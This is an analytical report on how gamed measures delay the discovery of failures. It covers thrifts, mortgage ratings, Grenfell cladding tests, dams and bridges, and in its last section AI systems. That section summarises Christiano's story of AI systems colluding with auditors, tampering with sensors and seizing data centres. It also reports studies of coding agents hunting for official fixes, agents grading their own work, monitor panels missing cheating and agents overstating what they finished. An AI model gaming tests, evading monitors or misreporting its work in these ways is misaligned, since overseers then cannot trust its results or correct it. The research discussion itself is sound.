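The increase in Kane and Yu's estimates comes partly from the rising cost of selling off failed thrifts, which they took from the government's actual closures. If selling costs had stayed at half a percent of assets, as DeGennaro and Thomson assumed for 1980, the bill for the thrifts still open would have been around $50 billion in each of the last four years. Kane and Yu consider this implausible given what the closures cost. They also find that waiting from 1986 to 1987 could have saved money under some assumptions, but that waiting until 1988 lost money at any constant rate of selling costs.

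In all three studies, waiting led to large losses, but the studies differ on how fast those losses grew. None shows a steady doubling.

### The thrifts that recovered

Some thrifts used the extra time to recover. Of 237 that were insolvent by ordinary accounting rules in 1982, 68 had regained solvency by the end of 1987. Another 77 were still insolvent, and the remaining 92 had merged, closed or received help from the insurance fund. Kane and Yu, who cite these figures, note that some of the 68 recovered by raising money from outside investors, which a stricter regulator would also have required.

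A recovery rate of 29% is not negligible, but conditions were about as favourable as the regulators could have hoped. Interest rates fell, the economy recovered and most of the industry was profitable in 1985 and 1986, as the US General Accounting Office (GAO) observed at the time.

The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill defended the decision to wait. They found that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks, and concluded that waiting had saved taxpayers money. But a few large gambles can outweigh many cautious recoveries, especially for taxpayers, because the insurance fund covered the losses of failed thrifts while the owners of recovered ones kept the gains. Kane and Yu count 747 recoveries and 685 new insolvencies from 1986 to 1989, and still conclude that waiting was a losing strategy overall.

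*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut) puts the final bill at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. Even after Congress had acknowledged the problem, officials badly underestimated it, partly because the thrifts' own reports had hidden so much of it. In August 1989 officials expected the main cleanup to cost about $50 billion, and less than two years later they expected it to cost $100 billion to $160 billion.

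Most of that money compensated insured depositors. It could not undo the decisions thrifts had made while insolvent, such as financing offices that nobody needed. Thomson cites an estimate that surplus commercial buildings of the 1980s cost $124 billion to $150 billion more than they were worth, and describes these losses as unrecoverable. Hundtofte, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found evidence that leniency towards thrifts contributed to a property boom in the 1980s and then a deeper slump in property and output. The CBO estimated that the crisis would reduce national output by a total of nearly $500 billion by 2000. That figure probably overlaps with the losses on surplus buildings, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

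### Acting before the evidence is complete

In 1974 two papers gave a general reason to treat irreversible losses differently from recoverable ones: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They argued that someone who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do something irreversible now, even if it looks slightly better on average than a reversible alternative.

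Suppose a landowner can cut down a forest and sell the timber for $18 million. Left standing, the forest is worth either $30 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a study due next year will show which. The average is $15 million, so an owner who compares averages will cut. But an owner who waits for the study can keep the forest if it proves valuable and cut it if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth $24 million on average, halfway between $30 million and $18 million. The $6 million gain over cutting now is the *option value* of waiting, and it exists even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

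When a measure has been gamed, doing nothing is often the choice that risks an irreversible loss. If there are rumours that an inspector faked a bridge's readings, the owner can close the bridge for a month, open the cables, and reopen the bridge if they are sound. A collapse can't be reversed, so the owner may have good reason to close the bridge before anyone has proved that the inspector cheated.

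However, the extra value of waiting comes entirely from what people learn in the meantime, so someone has to investigate when only a collapse would otherwise expose the gaming. If the study of the forest had been cancelled, waiting would have been worth no more than the $18 million from cutting. Closing a bridge for a month is of little use if nobody looks inside the cables, because the score will still be 92 when it reopens.

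The main objection is that protective measures can be irreversible too. A regulator who closes a thrift disperses its staff and customers, and can't bring it back if interest rates fall the next year. Closing all 237 insolvent thrifts in 1982 would have shut the 68 that later recovered. Irreversibility is then a reason to keep the thrift open as well as a reason for caution about the forest, and the option values on the two sides may cancel out.

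The objection is correct, but it is strongest against drastic measures. Regulators could have stopped insolvent thrifts from growing, or demanded new capital from their owners. They could also have taken thrifts into public ownership and sold them later, and taxpayers would then have shared in any recovery. Each of these steps would have limited the gambling while leaving the thrift in business.

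### Lost output after 2008

The largest loss linked to the cases in this report is the output that the US economy did not produce after the mortgage crisis. *How Bad Was It?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2013) estimated it at 40 to 90% of one year's output, or $6 trillion to $14 trillion. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2018) concluded that output was unlikely to return to its old trend, and put the loss at about $70,000 per American over a lifetime.

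Such estimates compare actual output with what the economy would have produced without the crisis, so they depend heavily on how long the gap lasts. Suppose a crisis reduces a country's output to 5% below the $100 billion a year it would otherwise have produced. If the gap closes evenly over ten years, the country loses about $28 billion in total. If the gap stays at 5% for fifty years, the country loses $250 billion.

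Economists also disagree about how much of the gap the crisis caused. In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (2017), John Fernald, Robert Hall, James Stock and Mark Watson attributed nearly all of the unusually weak recovery to slow productivity growth and a shrinking share of adults in the workforce. They argued that both had mostly begun before the crisis or had little to do with it. If they are right, the old trend was already ending, and comparing output with that trend overstates the loss the crisis caused.

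Researchers also disagree about how the crisis did its damage. Some emphasise the banks' losses on mortgage securities, while others emphasise households that spent less because their homes had lost value, as Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?* explains. In support of the second view, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes Mian and Sufi's finding that spending fell much more in areas where housing wealth dropped sharply. House prices, debt and spending had grown fast in the same areas before the recession, which is what one would expect if people had planned around wealth that later disappeared.

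The rating agencies were responsible for only part of the $6 trillion to $14 trillion loss, because careless lenders and optimistic buyers also helped to finance the housing boom. A tenth of the lower figure would be $600 billion, more than the $520 billion that financial institutions had written down by early 2009. People who had never bought a mortgage security probably bore much of the loss, and most of them had no claim to compensation.

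### What people got back

The table sorts the main losses in the human cases. The "avoided" column is the least certain, because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen.

| Case | Avoided | Undone | Compensated | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern cod | Further heavy fishing of a collapsed stock | Much of the stock, after more than 30 years | Part of the fishing crews' income | Decades of catches |
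| Savings and loans | Further gambling by thrifts that the government closed | The insolvency of thrifts that recovered | Insured depositors | Money spent on surplus buildings; other lost output |
| Mortgage ratings | More triple-A ratings for weak loans | The fall in price of securities that later repaid in full | Some investors and banks, through settlements and rescues | Output during and after the recession |
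| Brumadinho dam | Possibly deaths below other dams with unreliable certificates | None of the deaths | About €600 million in claims against TÜV SÜD still undecided | 270 lives |
| Morandi bridge | Possibly the failure of other viaducts | The road link, with a new bridge | Part of the families' losses | 43 lives |
| Taurus XL rockets | Further use of falsely certified aluminium | Some of the carbon measurements, with a replacement satellite in 2014 | $46 million, shared among NASA and other customers | Two satellites and years of data |

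## Whether the first failure comes early enough to save the rest

After the Morandi bridge fell, its operator could still close a motorway and check other viaducts. By the time the rating agencies began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007, investors already owned the securities and homeowners had already borrowed the money. Much of the difference is that viaducts usually fail one at a time, while the securities all depended on house prices.

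### One hundred dams

Suppose a country has 100 dams with the same hidden defect, and inspectors have certified all of them as stable. Each dam has a 1% chance of bursting in any given year.

If the dams fail *independently*, each one bursts for a local reason, such as a blocked drain, and one burst doesn't make another more likely. The chance that at least one of the 100 bursts in the first year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the first burst comes after about a year on average. Engineers then find the defect and can still repair the other 99 or so.

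Now suppose that only a severe earthquake can burst the dams. Such an earthquake has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy all 100 dams at once, which makes it a *common-cause failure*. The first failure would come after 100 years on average and would leave no dams to repair.

| | Independent failures | One shared shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year before anyone learns of the defect | 1 dam | 1 dam |
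| Chance of at least one burst in the first year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of no burst in 30 years | Practically zero | 74% |
| Average wait for the first burst | About 1 year | 100 years |
| Dams left to repair | About 99 | None |

Anyone who compared only the expected yearly losses would think the two situations equally dangerous. After 30 years, there would probably have been no failures among the dams that would fail only in an earthquake.

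The dams have the same defect in both cases, so when they fail independently, engineers can learn a lot about the other 99 from the first burst. They would learn little if each dam had a different flaw. It therefore helps if the dams share a weakness but don't all fail in the same event.

Small local failures can protect the other dams against the earthquake. If the dams face both risks, there is a 99% chance that a single dam bursts before the earthquake comes, and engineers can then strengthen the rest.

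They also have to work quickly. If they repair ten dams a year after the first burst, about five more will burst for local reasons before the work is done, compared with about 19 if they repair two a year.

Real cases are less tidy. Viaducts corrode at different rates and carry different traffic, so they tend to fail separately, even when the same company has written false reports about several of them. A few mortgage lenders failed before the rest, in late 2006, but house prices had already stopped rising, so these failures were early effects of a shock that was about to hit every mortgage pool. Similarly, the same rise in interest rates hurt all the savings and loan associations.

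### Grenfell Tower

The Grenfell Tower fire in London is the clearest example of a first failure that exposed many others. The fire started in a kitchen on June 14, 2017, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the 24-storey block of flats in aluminium composite material (ACM), panels with polyethylene between two thin aluminium sheets. Polyethylene is a plastic that burns fiercely, and the fire spread up the outside of the building.

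The goal was a wall that would not spread fire. Architects and builders can't set fire to a finished tower to check, so they relied on test results and certificates. The public inquiry into the fire found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and the insulation behind them, according to its final report in September 2024.

Arconic made the panels. Builders could rivet them on flat or fold them into hollow trays called cassettes, and Grenfell had cassettes. The cassette version did disastrously in a fire test that the company commissioned in 2004. The inquiry found that from 2005 until after the Grenfell fire, Arconic deliberately concealed how dangerous this version was. The company denies misleading anyone.

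Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. To sell it for tall buildings, the company had to pass a test in which a laboratory builds a section of wall several metres high and lights a fire at the bottom. The first wall failed. The second passed in 2014, but Celotex had added fire-resistant boards to it and left them out of its description of the wall. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, had relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of its product.

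The delay before the Grenfell Tower fire was about 12 years, counting from 2005. A fire usually starts in one building at a time, so hundreds of other towers with similar panels were still standing when Grenfell burned, and officials began to look for them.

The UK housing ministry's monthly release *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026) counts 516 tall buildings in England with ACM cladding that probably broke the building regulations. By the end of July 2026, builders had finished work on 478 of them, or 93%.

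The search also found other kinds of unsafe cladding, and the government extended it to buildings between 11 and 18 metres high. MHCLG was monitoring 4,697 buildings at the end of July. About 104,000 homes that month were in buildings where work had not begun. *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) gives newer official figures: 4,732 buildings, of which 1,878 were finished, 743 were under way and 2,111 had not started. The ministry estimates the total at 5,900 to 7,400 buildings, including more than a quarter of all residential buildings over 18 metres.

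The ministry expects the repairs to cost between £11.8 billion and £22.7 billion, with a central estimate of £15.1 billion. The government would pay about £8.9 billion of that, and developers, housing associations and others would pay the rest. These figures cover only the outer walls, and many of the buildings have other fire safety defects.

Apps, a journalist who has written a book about the fire, calculates that the work will take about three decades at the current pace. He reports that builders finished only 45 buildings in the latest quarter. At that rate, the 2,854 unfinished buildings would take about 16 years. If the ministry also finds the 1,100 to 2,600 further buildings that it expects to add to its programmes, the work would take 22 to 30 years, so his figure is at the high end but possible. (A single quarter is a shaky basis for a forecast. In July alone the number of finished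 buildings rose by 152, but largely because the ministry added records of social housing that landlords had already repaired.)

Much of the delay comes from disputes over who should pay. Developers are suing contractors, who are suing architects, who are suing manufacturers, in more than 100 court cases worth an estimated £1.2 billion. A building's owner often wants it to meet the regulations in full, while the developer offers only to remove the risk to life. Each side hires a fire engineer, and the official guidance leaves so much to the engineer's judgement that the two often disagree. Scaffolders and specialists in outer walls are also scarce. Buildings over 18 metres also need the regulator's approval, which was taking 33 weeks according to Loc (2026), *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*.

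A bill before Parliament would give owners 12 months to assess their walls and 15 months to produce a plan for repairs. They could face fines of up to £500,000, and anyone who deliberately left a building unrepaired without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years. Apps expects this to work against a small number of stubborn owners but not to settle the arguments over money.

### The case for learning from failure

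*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) defended the idea that people become safer by making mistakes. Wildavsky, a political scientist, wrote it as a letter four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that early models of a technology are rarely reliable, and that people improve them by using them and correcting what goes wrong. Society would never have had the steam engine if it had demanded proof of safety first. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors remain uncorrected.

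In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means preventing dangers before they appear, with *resilience*, which means coping with them afterwards. He generally preferred resilience, because nobody can foresee every danger and money spent guarding against imaginary ones cannot be spent on real ones. But he accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

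For a failure to save the rest, four things have to be true:

- the failure is small compared with what is still at risk;
- it happens separately from the others;
- people explain it correctly;
- they act on the explanation before the others fail.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of Wildavsky's book, quotes him as saying that people should "sample the unknown in small doses". A village that tries a new kind of dam on a small pond will learn something, and a failure there would do little damage. At Brumadinho, the dam that failed was full-sized, and there were people in the canteen below it.

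Wildavsky also wrote that backups work only as long as a part can fail without its backup failing too. Short calls this caveat critical, because in large, complex systems one failure can easily set off another. Similarly, a second inspector adds little if both make the same mistakes, which is also a worry when AI models check each other. In his letter, Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the energy supply, since a country with several sources can cope when one of them fails. He was suspicious of central safety rules for the same reason, since if a rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake.

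A correct explanation takes more than experience. Short objects that Wildavsky relied too heavily on trial and error and too little on basic science, without which people may not understand what they have seen. After the first Taurus XL failure, for example, engineers replaced the gas system but still lost a second satellite. Short adds that governments' monitoring of public health, a form of anticipation, helped people discover many hazards.

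He also objects that trial and error can be unfair even if society as a whole gains from it. The people who suffer from an error often neither chose the trial nor profited from it, just as Grenfell's residents did not choose the panels.

Gaming causes a further problem for Wildavsky's argument. Arconic's failed test in 2004 was the kind of failure he hoped for. It cost little, hurt nobody, happened in a laboratory and could have kept the cassettes off tall buildings. If the inquiry is right, the company hid the result, and the lesson came only after much greater harm. People who game a proxy have a reason to hide small failures in particular, because these are the ones they can hide, so everyone else is left to learn from the large ones.

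### Success and thinner margins

In *Success Through Failure*, the engineer and historian Henry Petroski (2013) imagines that the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Rival companies would have built larger, cheaper copies, with gradually thinner hulls and fewer lifeboats. Sooner or later one of these ships would have hit an iceberg. The real *Titanic* sank on its first voyage, before the copies existed.

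Delay therefore does more harm than the dam example suggests. That example holds the number and strength of dams constant, but in reality people build more of whatever seems to work, often with less spare strength. Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, quoted in Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, describes failures as apparently inevitable after long success, because success "encourages lower margins of safety".

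His main example is the suspension bridge. Wind destroyed many of them in the nineteenth century. After studying these failures, John Roebling gave his bridges heavy decks, stiff trusses and extra diagonal cables. Later engineers admired his Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 as a success and removed these protections one by one. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no diagonal cables but kept a very deep truss. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had no stiffening truss, and its main span of 3,500 feet was almost twice the previous record. Its weight kept it steady in the wind.

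In the late 1930s engineers applied the same slender style to narrow, light bridges. Two that opened in 1939, the Bronx-Whitestone in New York and the Deer Isle in Maine, began to move in the wind. Engineers disagreed about the cause, but apparently nobody expected a collapse. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940, swayed so much that people drove across it for fun, and collapsed after four months.

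No one had to cheat for this to happen. Engineers took the survival of earlier bridges as evidence that those bridges were stronger than necessary. Some were, but the engineers could not tell from the record by how much.

Petroski also took up the more ambitious claim that major bridge failures come about every 30 years. In American Scientist he credits it to Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, who noticed the pattern in the 1970s. Discover lists the collapses: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. One possible explanation is that engineers retire and their successors forget why the old precautions existed.

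The pattern is too weak to support a forecast. It rests on four gaps between five collapses, and many other bridges have fallen. The pattern put the next failure around 2000, and in a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski suggested that the closure of London's Millennium Bridge might count, though that footbridge swayed but didn't fall. In 1993 he had predicted that the next bridge to fail would probably be *cable-stayed*, with cables running straight from the towers to the deck. The Morandi bridge was an early bridge of roughly this kind, but it fell after 51 years because of corrosion, not because its designer had copied a long line of successes.

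The evidence that success can lead designers to reduce safety margins is better, since Petroski can point to the parts they left out. He also mentions some engineers' counterargument that if structures never failed, people would be building them too strong and wasting money that could do more good elsewhere.

### Warnings that nobody put together

The sociologist Barry Turner was gloomier than Wildavsky about small failures. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied 84 official reports on British accidents. He found that disasters often follow an *incubation period*, sometimes lasting years, in which events that don't fit people's beliefs about the danger build up without anyone noticing them or seeing what they mean together.

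One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, most of them children. Another heap above the village had slid in 1944, and in 1963 a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. Turner gives several reasons why such warnings fail. Organisations dismiss complaints from outsiders, different people hold different pieces of the information, and staff dealing with one obvious problem may overlook a worse one.

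Grenfell had a long incubation period too. In 1999 a fire spread up the outside of a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, and killed a man. A government-commissioned test in 2001 showed that ACM panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but the inquiry found that officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people. The coroner later asked the government to review its fire safety guidance, but the government had not finished the review when Grenfell burned in 2017.

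The 2014 fire at the Lacrosse building in Melbourne was close to an ideal warning. A cigarette on a balcony set fire to similar panels, and the flames climbed to the roof within minutes. Nobody died, and the fire service identified the cladding as the reason the fire spread so quickly. Britain did not ban combustible cladding on new high-rise homes until 2018, after the Grenfell fire.

The Brumadinho collapse also followed an earlier one. In November 2015 the Fundão dam, in the same Brazilian state, liquefied and killed 19 people. Vale owned half of the company that ran it. Engineers published an explanation of the failure in 2016, but TÜV SÜD still certified Dam I at Brumadinho in 2018.

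Turner studied only disasters, which weakens his evidence. After a disaster it is easy to pick out the letters and small fires that pointed to the danger, but officials also receive many worrying letters about things that never go wrong. Nobody knows how many equally serious warnings were false alarms, or how many prompted action in time. Failing to act on the 2001 test is harder to excuse on these grounds, because it was a direct trial of the material that later burned.

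### How the human cases compare

| Case | Was the first failure small? | Did units fail separately? | Did people explain it correctly? | Did they act in time to save others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern cod | No, most of the stock was gone | No, it was a single stock | Partly; researchers still disagree | Only after the collapse |
| Savings and loans | Yes, for a single association | No, interest rates hit all of them | Yes, outsiders had by 1985 | No, the full cleanup began in 1989 |
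| Mortgage ratings | Yes, a few lenders and deals in 2006 | No, house prices affected all of them | Partly | No |
| Grenfell Tower | No, 72 people died | Yes | Yes | Mostly for ACM towers, slowly for the rest |
| Brumadinho dam | No, 270 people died | Yes | Yes, apart from the exact trigger | Possibly; TÜV SÜD stopped vouching for nine other dams |
| Morandi bridge | No, 43 people died | Yes | Yes | Possibly, for other viaducts |
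| Taurus XL rockets | Nobody died, but NASA lost a satellite | Yes | Not until after the second loss | No, not for the second satellite |

The table starts from the failure that set off each crisis or investigation. The entries for Brumadinho and Grenfell would be different if they started from Fundão and the Melbourne fire. Explanations of those earlier failures were available, but the people responsible for the Brumadinho dam and Grenfell Tower did not act on them.

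None of these cases meets all four conditions, but the sample makes learning from failure look worse than it is, because cases in which everything goes well rarely lead to a public inquiry. One such case that did become famous is the Millennium Bridge, which opened in 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd. Its designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not the slight sideways push. Engineers identified the cause and fitted dampers to absorb the movement, and designers of later footbridges could allow for the effect. But nobody had falsified a test of the bridge, and thousands of people could feel it moving.

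## Whether AI systems would lengthen or shorten the delay

People quickly fix a fault as obvious as the Millennium Bridge's sway, so the faults that remain tend to be ones that take longer to appear. Training could likewise leave AI systems with gaming that takes years to show, if developers remove only the gaming they notice. But AI also makes work much easier to check, and a system that does a task a million times will run into rare failures sooner than a person would.

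### The argument for a longer delay

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers train AI systems on measured results, or keep the systems with the best results and drop the others.
2. When people discover that a system has gamed a measure, they penalise it, and that kind of gaming becomes rarer.
3. They can penalise only the gaming they discover before the evaluation ends.

If all three are true, most of the gaming that survives will be gaming that shows later.

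Suppose there are 100 ways to game a measure. Half take an average of 1 year to be discovered and half take an average of 10 years, with the delays in each group following an exponential distribution. Developers check the results for two years and remove every one they discover. They remove about 43 from the quick group (50 × (1 − e^−2)) and about 9 from the slow group (50 × (1 − e^−0.2)). Of the 48 that remain, 41 (86%) are from the slow group.

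| Length of the check | Quick kinds left | Slow kinds left | Share that is slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 6 months | 30 | 48 | 61% |
| 1 year | 18 | 45 | 71% |
| 2 years | 7 | 41 | 86% |
| 5 years | Fewer than 1 | 30 | 99% |

A longer check always leaves fewer ways to game the measure, but its overall effect depends on what the system does whenever developers remove a method. If the system goes back to honest work, the two-year check cuts gaming roughly in half. If it switches to one of the remaining methods, there is as much gaming as before, and the gaming takes an average of 8.7 years to be exposed instead of 5.5.

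Developers could easily miss this change. They take about nine months on average to discover the 52 kinds of gaming that they do catch, so judging by their own records, they would appear to discover gaming quickly.

The argument does not require a system that plans ahead. A method can survive just because it hasn't failed yet, like the bets made by the fund managers Foster and Young describe, which rarely lose. But a system that could predict which methods the check would catch could avoid them from the start.

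### Christiano's story

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the fullest version of this argument in a short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI systems gradually take over factories, shipping, investment and much of national defence. People soon can't understand why a factory has a particular design or why an investment makes sense, so they judge by results. They see that their bank balances grow, customers like the products and cities stay safe in war games.

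The first failures are limited and easy to recognise. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which the client discovers when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted messages from the city make everything look fine.

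People respond sensibly to each failure. They train financial advisers with a large penalty for any gain that later turns out to be fraudulent. They replace false audit figures with the corrected ones and add a penalty for the error. The military stops relying on messages from the city and adds satellites. People also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would record an attempt to tamper with one. Later, governments set up a system of surveillance and liability that holds someone responsible for each drone attack, because drones could otherwise steal, kidnap and extort without being traced.

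These repairs work for a long time. AI systems stop doing things that people would later recognise as fraud, and most people are healthier and richer. In the table's terms, every repair lengthens the check. But the systems still optimise what the sensors and auditors will eventually report, and other AI systems now build and maintain most of the sensors.

Meanwhile the economy becomes too complicated for anyone to inspect. People who take a factory apart find machines whose purpose they can't work out. Ordinary AI auditors tell them there is no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate. People grow numb to warnings because they can't tell real ones from bogus ones.

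Finally, the system for detecting problems breaks down. Machines plant security flaws in some sensors and destroy others. They seize data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The sensors report nothing wrong, so the records never show a failure.

Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and that each of these might be at the 10th to 20th percentile of what he thought likely. He also left out the huge amount of alignment research that would be under way, much of it AI-assisted.

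Some of his variations would shorten the delay. If the systems had an unrelated goal and behaved well only to gain power, he thought the failure would usually come somewhat earlier. In a less competent society, AI systems might commit fraud and theft everywhere, and the mechanisms for correcting them might collapse much sooner. Slower change would make the story less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

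The story also assumes that when developers penalise a system for fraud, it learns to avoid only the fraud that people will discover. It might instead learn not to commit fraud at all. Developers would see the same behaviour in both cases until the check ended.

### Gaming by current models

The first premise concerns how developers train coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. In a typical training task, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and it earns a reward if its repair passes a set of hidden tests.

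*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined how agents behave when such a task is hard. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, three times per task. Eight of the models came from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, and the ninth was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Gui had cut off network access and deleted all later versions of the code, so the models could not find the official fix.

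Nearly every model looked for it anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, a DeepSeek model noted that the task looked like a benchmark and that the official repair might still be somewhere in the project's history. It searched the history, tried the internet and then scanned the whole disk for another copy of the code. Attempts were rare on easy problems, and no model made one when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. (Some of the commands that Gui counted, such as listing the installed software, can also have innocent uses.)

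Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. In 2025, people reported that an earlier Claude model had looked up future fixes in a well-known coding benchmark, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer do this. That fits the second premise, that gaming becomes rarer once people discover it. But a test for one kind of gaming can't show whether a model has become honest or has switched to another kind.

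Anyone who read the log of the agent's commands could easily see all of this gaming. Gaming is harder to detect when the agent also produces the evidence. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models gamed the measure 2.9% of the time on narrow tasks, such as producing a working piece of code, and 30.5% of the time on open-ended tasks, where they also handled data, evaluation and reporting. On one open-ended task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and then graded itself.

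Huang and colleagues then allowed the models to cheat to see how often a reviewer would catch it. A panel of three language models, which saw only the submitted code and the reported score, missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases (6.5%) and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. Indirect methods got past the panel more often than the most direct ones, which scored highest but were often easy to spot. The true miss rate may be higher, because language models also confirmed the cases and could have missed the same ones as the panel. Other research suggests that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its gaming.

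Gaming that reviewers miss can still come to light quickly. A false research result may surface next week if someone repeats the experiment, or never if nobody does.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to what users would find after the evaluation. Agents had to build 30 programs, from a small data reader to a whole operating system, and could see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests combined the features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and searching separately, and a hidden test might need both at once.

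Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some over 25,000 lines. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

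Deliberate tricks like that explain only part of the gap. Many agents built features that worked separately but not together, which may reflect a lack of skill. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, so more capable systems do not always game a measure more. A customer who saw only the visible tests could not have told the good programs from the bad ones, but a developer with the hidden tests could have done so the same day.

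Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that in everyday use, AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. This is one researcher's experience and not a measurement, but it matches the two experiments on where gaming is most common.

### When evaluators can't keep up

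*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect gaming to continue after each repair. In its model, a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the system will put too little effort into the others if the evaluation influences its behaviour at all.

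Suppose a system has 100 hours to divide between two equally important aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives a total quality of 14.1. If the system gives equal weight to total quality and to an evaluation that covers only the first aspect, the second aspect counts for half as much as the first. It then spends 80 hours on the first and 20 on the second, and total quality falls to 13.4.

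The problem grows when a system can use many tools, such as a web browser, a database and an email account, because things can go wrong in each combination of tools. With 10 tools there are 10 single tools and 45 pairs to check, or 55 things in all. With 100 tools there are 5,050. Evaluators who can afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of these in the first case and 10% in the second. (This assumes that every pair of tools matters. The proof needs only a fixed share of them to matter, and an evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the number of pairs.)

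Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system would spend part of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate. More capability could then leave its users worse off. They say clearly that they have not proved this.

The conjecture rests partly on the idea that better systems are harder to evaluate even if they don't try to be. Consistent with this, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its model Astra can reveal about possible misbehaviour. But people can also use better models as evaluators.

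The model has only one period, so it does not directly support a longer delay. It predicts that systems will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out, but the neglected part could fail the next day. The prediction of a longer delay also depends on the third premise, that the evaluation tends to leave out problems that appear late.

### Code that works now and costs more later

Software is a good place to test that premise, because people can quickly check whether a program works but learn only later how hard it is to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI tool that can edit many files on its own, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

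In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high. The study also found that such increases slow projects down later.

The link between the early benefit and the later harm is weaker than it seems. By the study's estimate, complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel out the extra speed. The researchers think many developers may simply have become frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Most of the rise in warnings and complexity came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size, the Cursor projects' code was about 9% more complex, and the increase in warnings was no longer significant. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March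 2025, so the results reflect much weaker models than those of late 2026.

Later studies found similar problems in newer systems. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements changed. The code became steadily more repetitive and tangled, and did so faster than code in comparable projects by people. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the decline. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects to see whether the flaws they introduced persisted, and concluded that AI coding assistants create hidden maintenance work.

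*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what the argument predicts. It compared 508 files written by AI agents with 508 files written by people for the same 100 projects. In the first month, developers changed the AI-written files about half as often, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole study, developers made 181 bug fixes to the AI-written files and 284 to the human-written files.

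This could mean that the AI-written code was better, but Sawada and colleagues caution that developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the files were hardly used. The monthly comparison covers only six months. In the earlier illustration, six months would reveal 39% of the quick problems but only 5% of the slow ones, so the study is much better evidence against quick problems than against slow ones.

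These studies show that people often accept AI-written code before they know how much work it will take to maintain. None of them shows an AI system choosing problems that appear slowly over ones that appear quickly.

### How long the agent incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

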